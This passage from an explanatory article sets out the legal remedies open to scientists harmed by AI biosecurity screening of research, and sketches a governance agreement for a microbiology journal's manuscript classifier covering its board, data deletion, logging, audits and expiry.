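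Scientists who censor themselves have the weakest legal case. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit by people who said Army surveillance of civilians discouraged them from speaking. The Court ruled that they had not shown a specific harm. A virologist who sued after dropping a project for fear that the software would flag it would probably lose for the same reason.

### Academic freedom

European law protects academic freedom more explicitly. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research "shall be free of constraint", but the Charter binds national governments only when they apply EU law. Germany's constitution guarantees freedom of research. A German scientist can bring a constitutional complaint after trying the ordinary courts, but judges must weigh this freedom against other constitutional rights, including the right to life.

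The US Constitution does not mention academic freedom. The Supreme Court called it "a special concern of the First Amendment" in 1967, but lower courts disagree about whom it protects. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled against professors in Virginia who needed permission to view sexually explicit material on state computers, even for research. It held that any constitutional right to academic freedom belongs to the university, not to its professors. Such a right would be little help to a scientist whose own university used the software's flags against her. A tenure contract that promises academic freedom may protect her better.

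### Who can sue, and when

| Law | Who can act, and when | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A person whose data someone has misused can complain to a regulator or sue | An order to stop or delete, a fine, or compensation if the person shows actual damage |
| EU AI Act | Anyone can complain to a regulator about a breach | A fine or an order to withdraw the system; the act creates no right to damages |
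| US First Amendment | A person whom the government has censored, or is about to censor | An order against the policy or ban; damages from federal officials are rare |
| US Privacy Act | A citizen or permanent resident harmed by an agency's record | Correction in some cases; damages if the violation was intentional or willful |
| EU Charter | A person affected by a national measure that applies EU law, usually through a national court | The court sets the measure aside |
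| Employment contract | A scientist whose employer breaks its promise | Damages, and sometimes the job back |

US scientists who lose grants may need two lawsuits, one to recover the money and one to challenge the policy behind the cancellations. In August 2025 the Supreme Court temporarily let NIH keep hundreds of grants cancelled, because claims for the money probably belonged in a court that hears financial claims against the government. Challenges to the policy could stay in an ordinary federal court.

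All of these routes are slow. The humanities scholars waited 13 months for their ruling. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice ruled three and a half years after the regulator rejected the complaint. When the same court ruled in October 2020 that a Hungarian law violated academic freedom, the law's target, Central European University, had already moved most of its teaching to Vienna. A judgment can deter other officials, but it may come too late for a doctoral student or a laboratory that has run out of money.

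### A specification for a journal

Suppose a microbiology journal receives 3,000 manuscripts a year and wants to screen them with the classifier from the earlier example, which has 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity. If 0.1 percent of the manuscripts were dangerous, the classifier would flag about 33 a year, 30 of them harmless. Experts could easily read all the flagged manuscripts.

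A seven-member board would govern the tool. A scientific society would choose three members, a biosafety association two, a library association one and the publisher one. Each organization could remove only its own members. Changing the criterion or giving anyone new access would take five votes, and any three members could suspend screening for 30 days. The journal would put the following rules in its agreement with authors:

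| Clause | Rule | After a change of owner | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Flags serve only to choose manuscripts for expert biosecurity review | Binds a buyer who takes over the agreement | A new law can override it |
| Data | Delete unflagged scores after 7 days, and flagged records a year after the decision or at the end of any appeal; keep only totals | Deleted data stay deleted; the buyer could keep more in future | The same, but a law or court order could forbid further deletion |
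| Names | Give no names, manuscript numbers or flags to employers, funders or other journals; tell the author of any disclosure that a law compels | Binds a buyer who takes over the agreement | A law can compel disclosure and forbid telling the author |
| Log | Record every run, its criterion and every recipient; send the library association a sealed copy each week | Old copies survive; the buyer could stop sending new ones | Copies abroad are harder to seize |
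| Audit | The society appoints an outside auditor each year, who publishes totals | Survives while the society can enforce its contract | Survives unless officials block access |
| Expiry | Screening ends after two years, or on a sale, unless five board members renew it | Stops a careless buyer; a determined one may try to replace the board | A law can order screening to continue |

The names clause needs one exception. If an expert confirms an urgent danger, the journal can send the health agency the relevant passage or DNA sequence without the author's name. The agency might still identify the author from the work, so the journal should record the disclosure and explain it to the author.

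Preprint servers do change owners. The publisher Elsevier bought SSRN in 2016, and bioRxiv moved from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory to a new nonprofit organization, openRxiv, in 2025. If a buyer acquires a whole company, the company's existing contracts normally stay in force. If it buys only the journal, it may not take on all of them, so the sale contract should require it to accept the agreements with authors. Even then, the buyer could offer worse terms to authors who submit later.

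The strongest protection against a new owner is for the scientific society to own the journal's title and license it to the publisher, as many societies already do. The license could require the publisher to keep the board and the audit. If a buyer dismissed the board, the society could take the title to another publisher, even if no author had discovered a flag.

No private agreement can override a new law. The GDPR would limit what a European government could demand for ordinary purposes, but it would offer much less protection if the government invoked national security. The deletion rule is the most reliable safeguard against a government willing to change the law, because officials cannot recover scores the journal has already destroyed, even if they order it to keep future ones.
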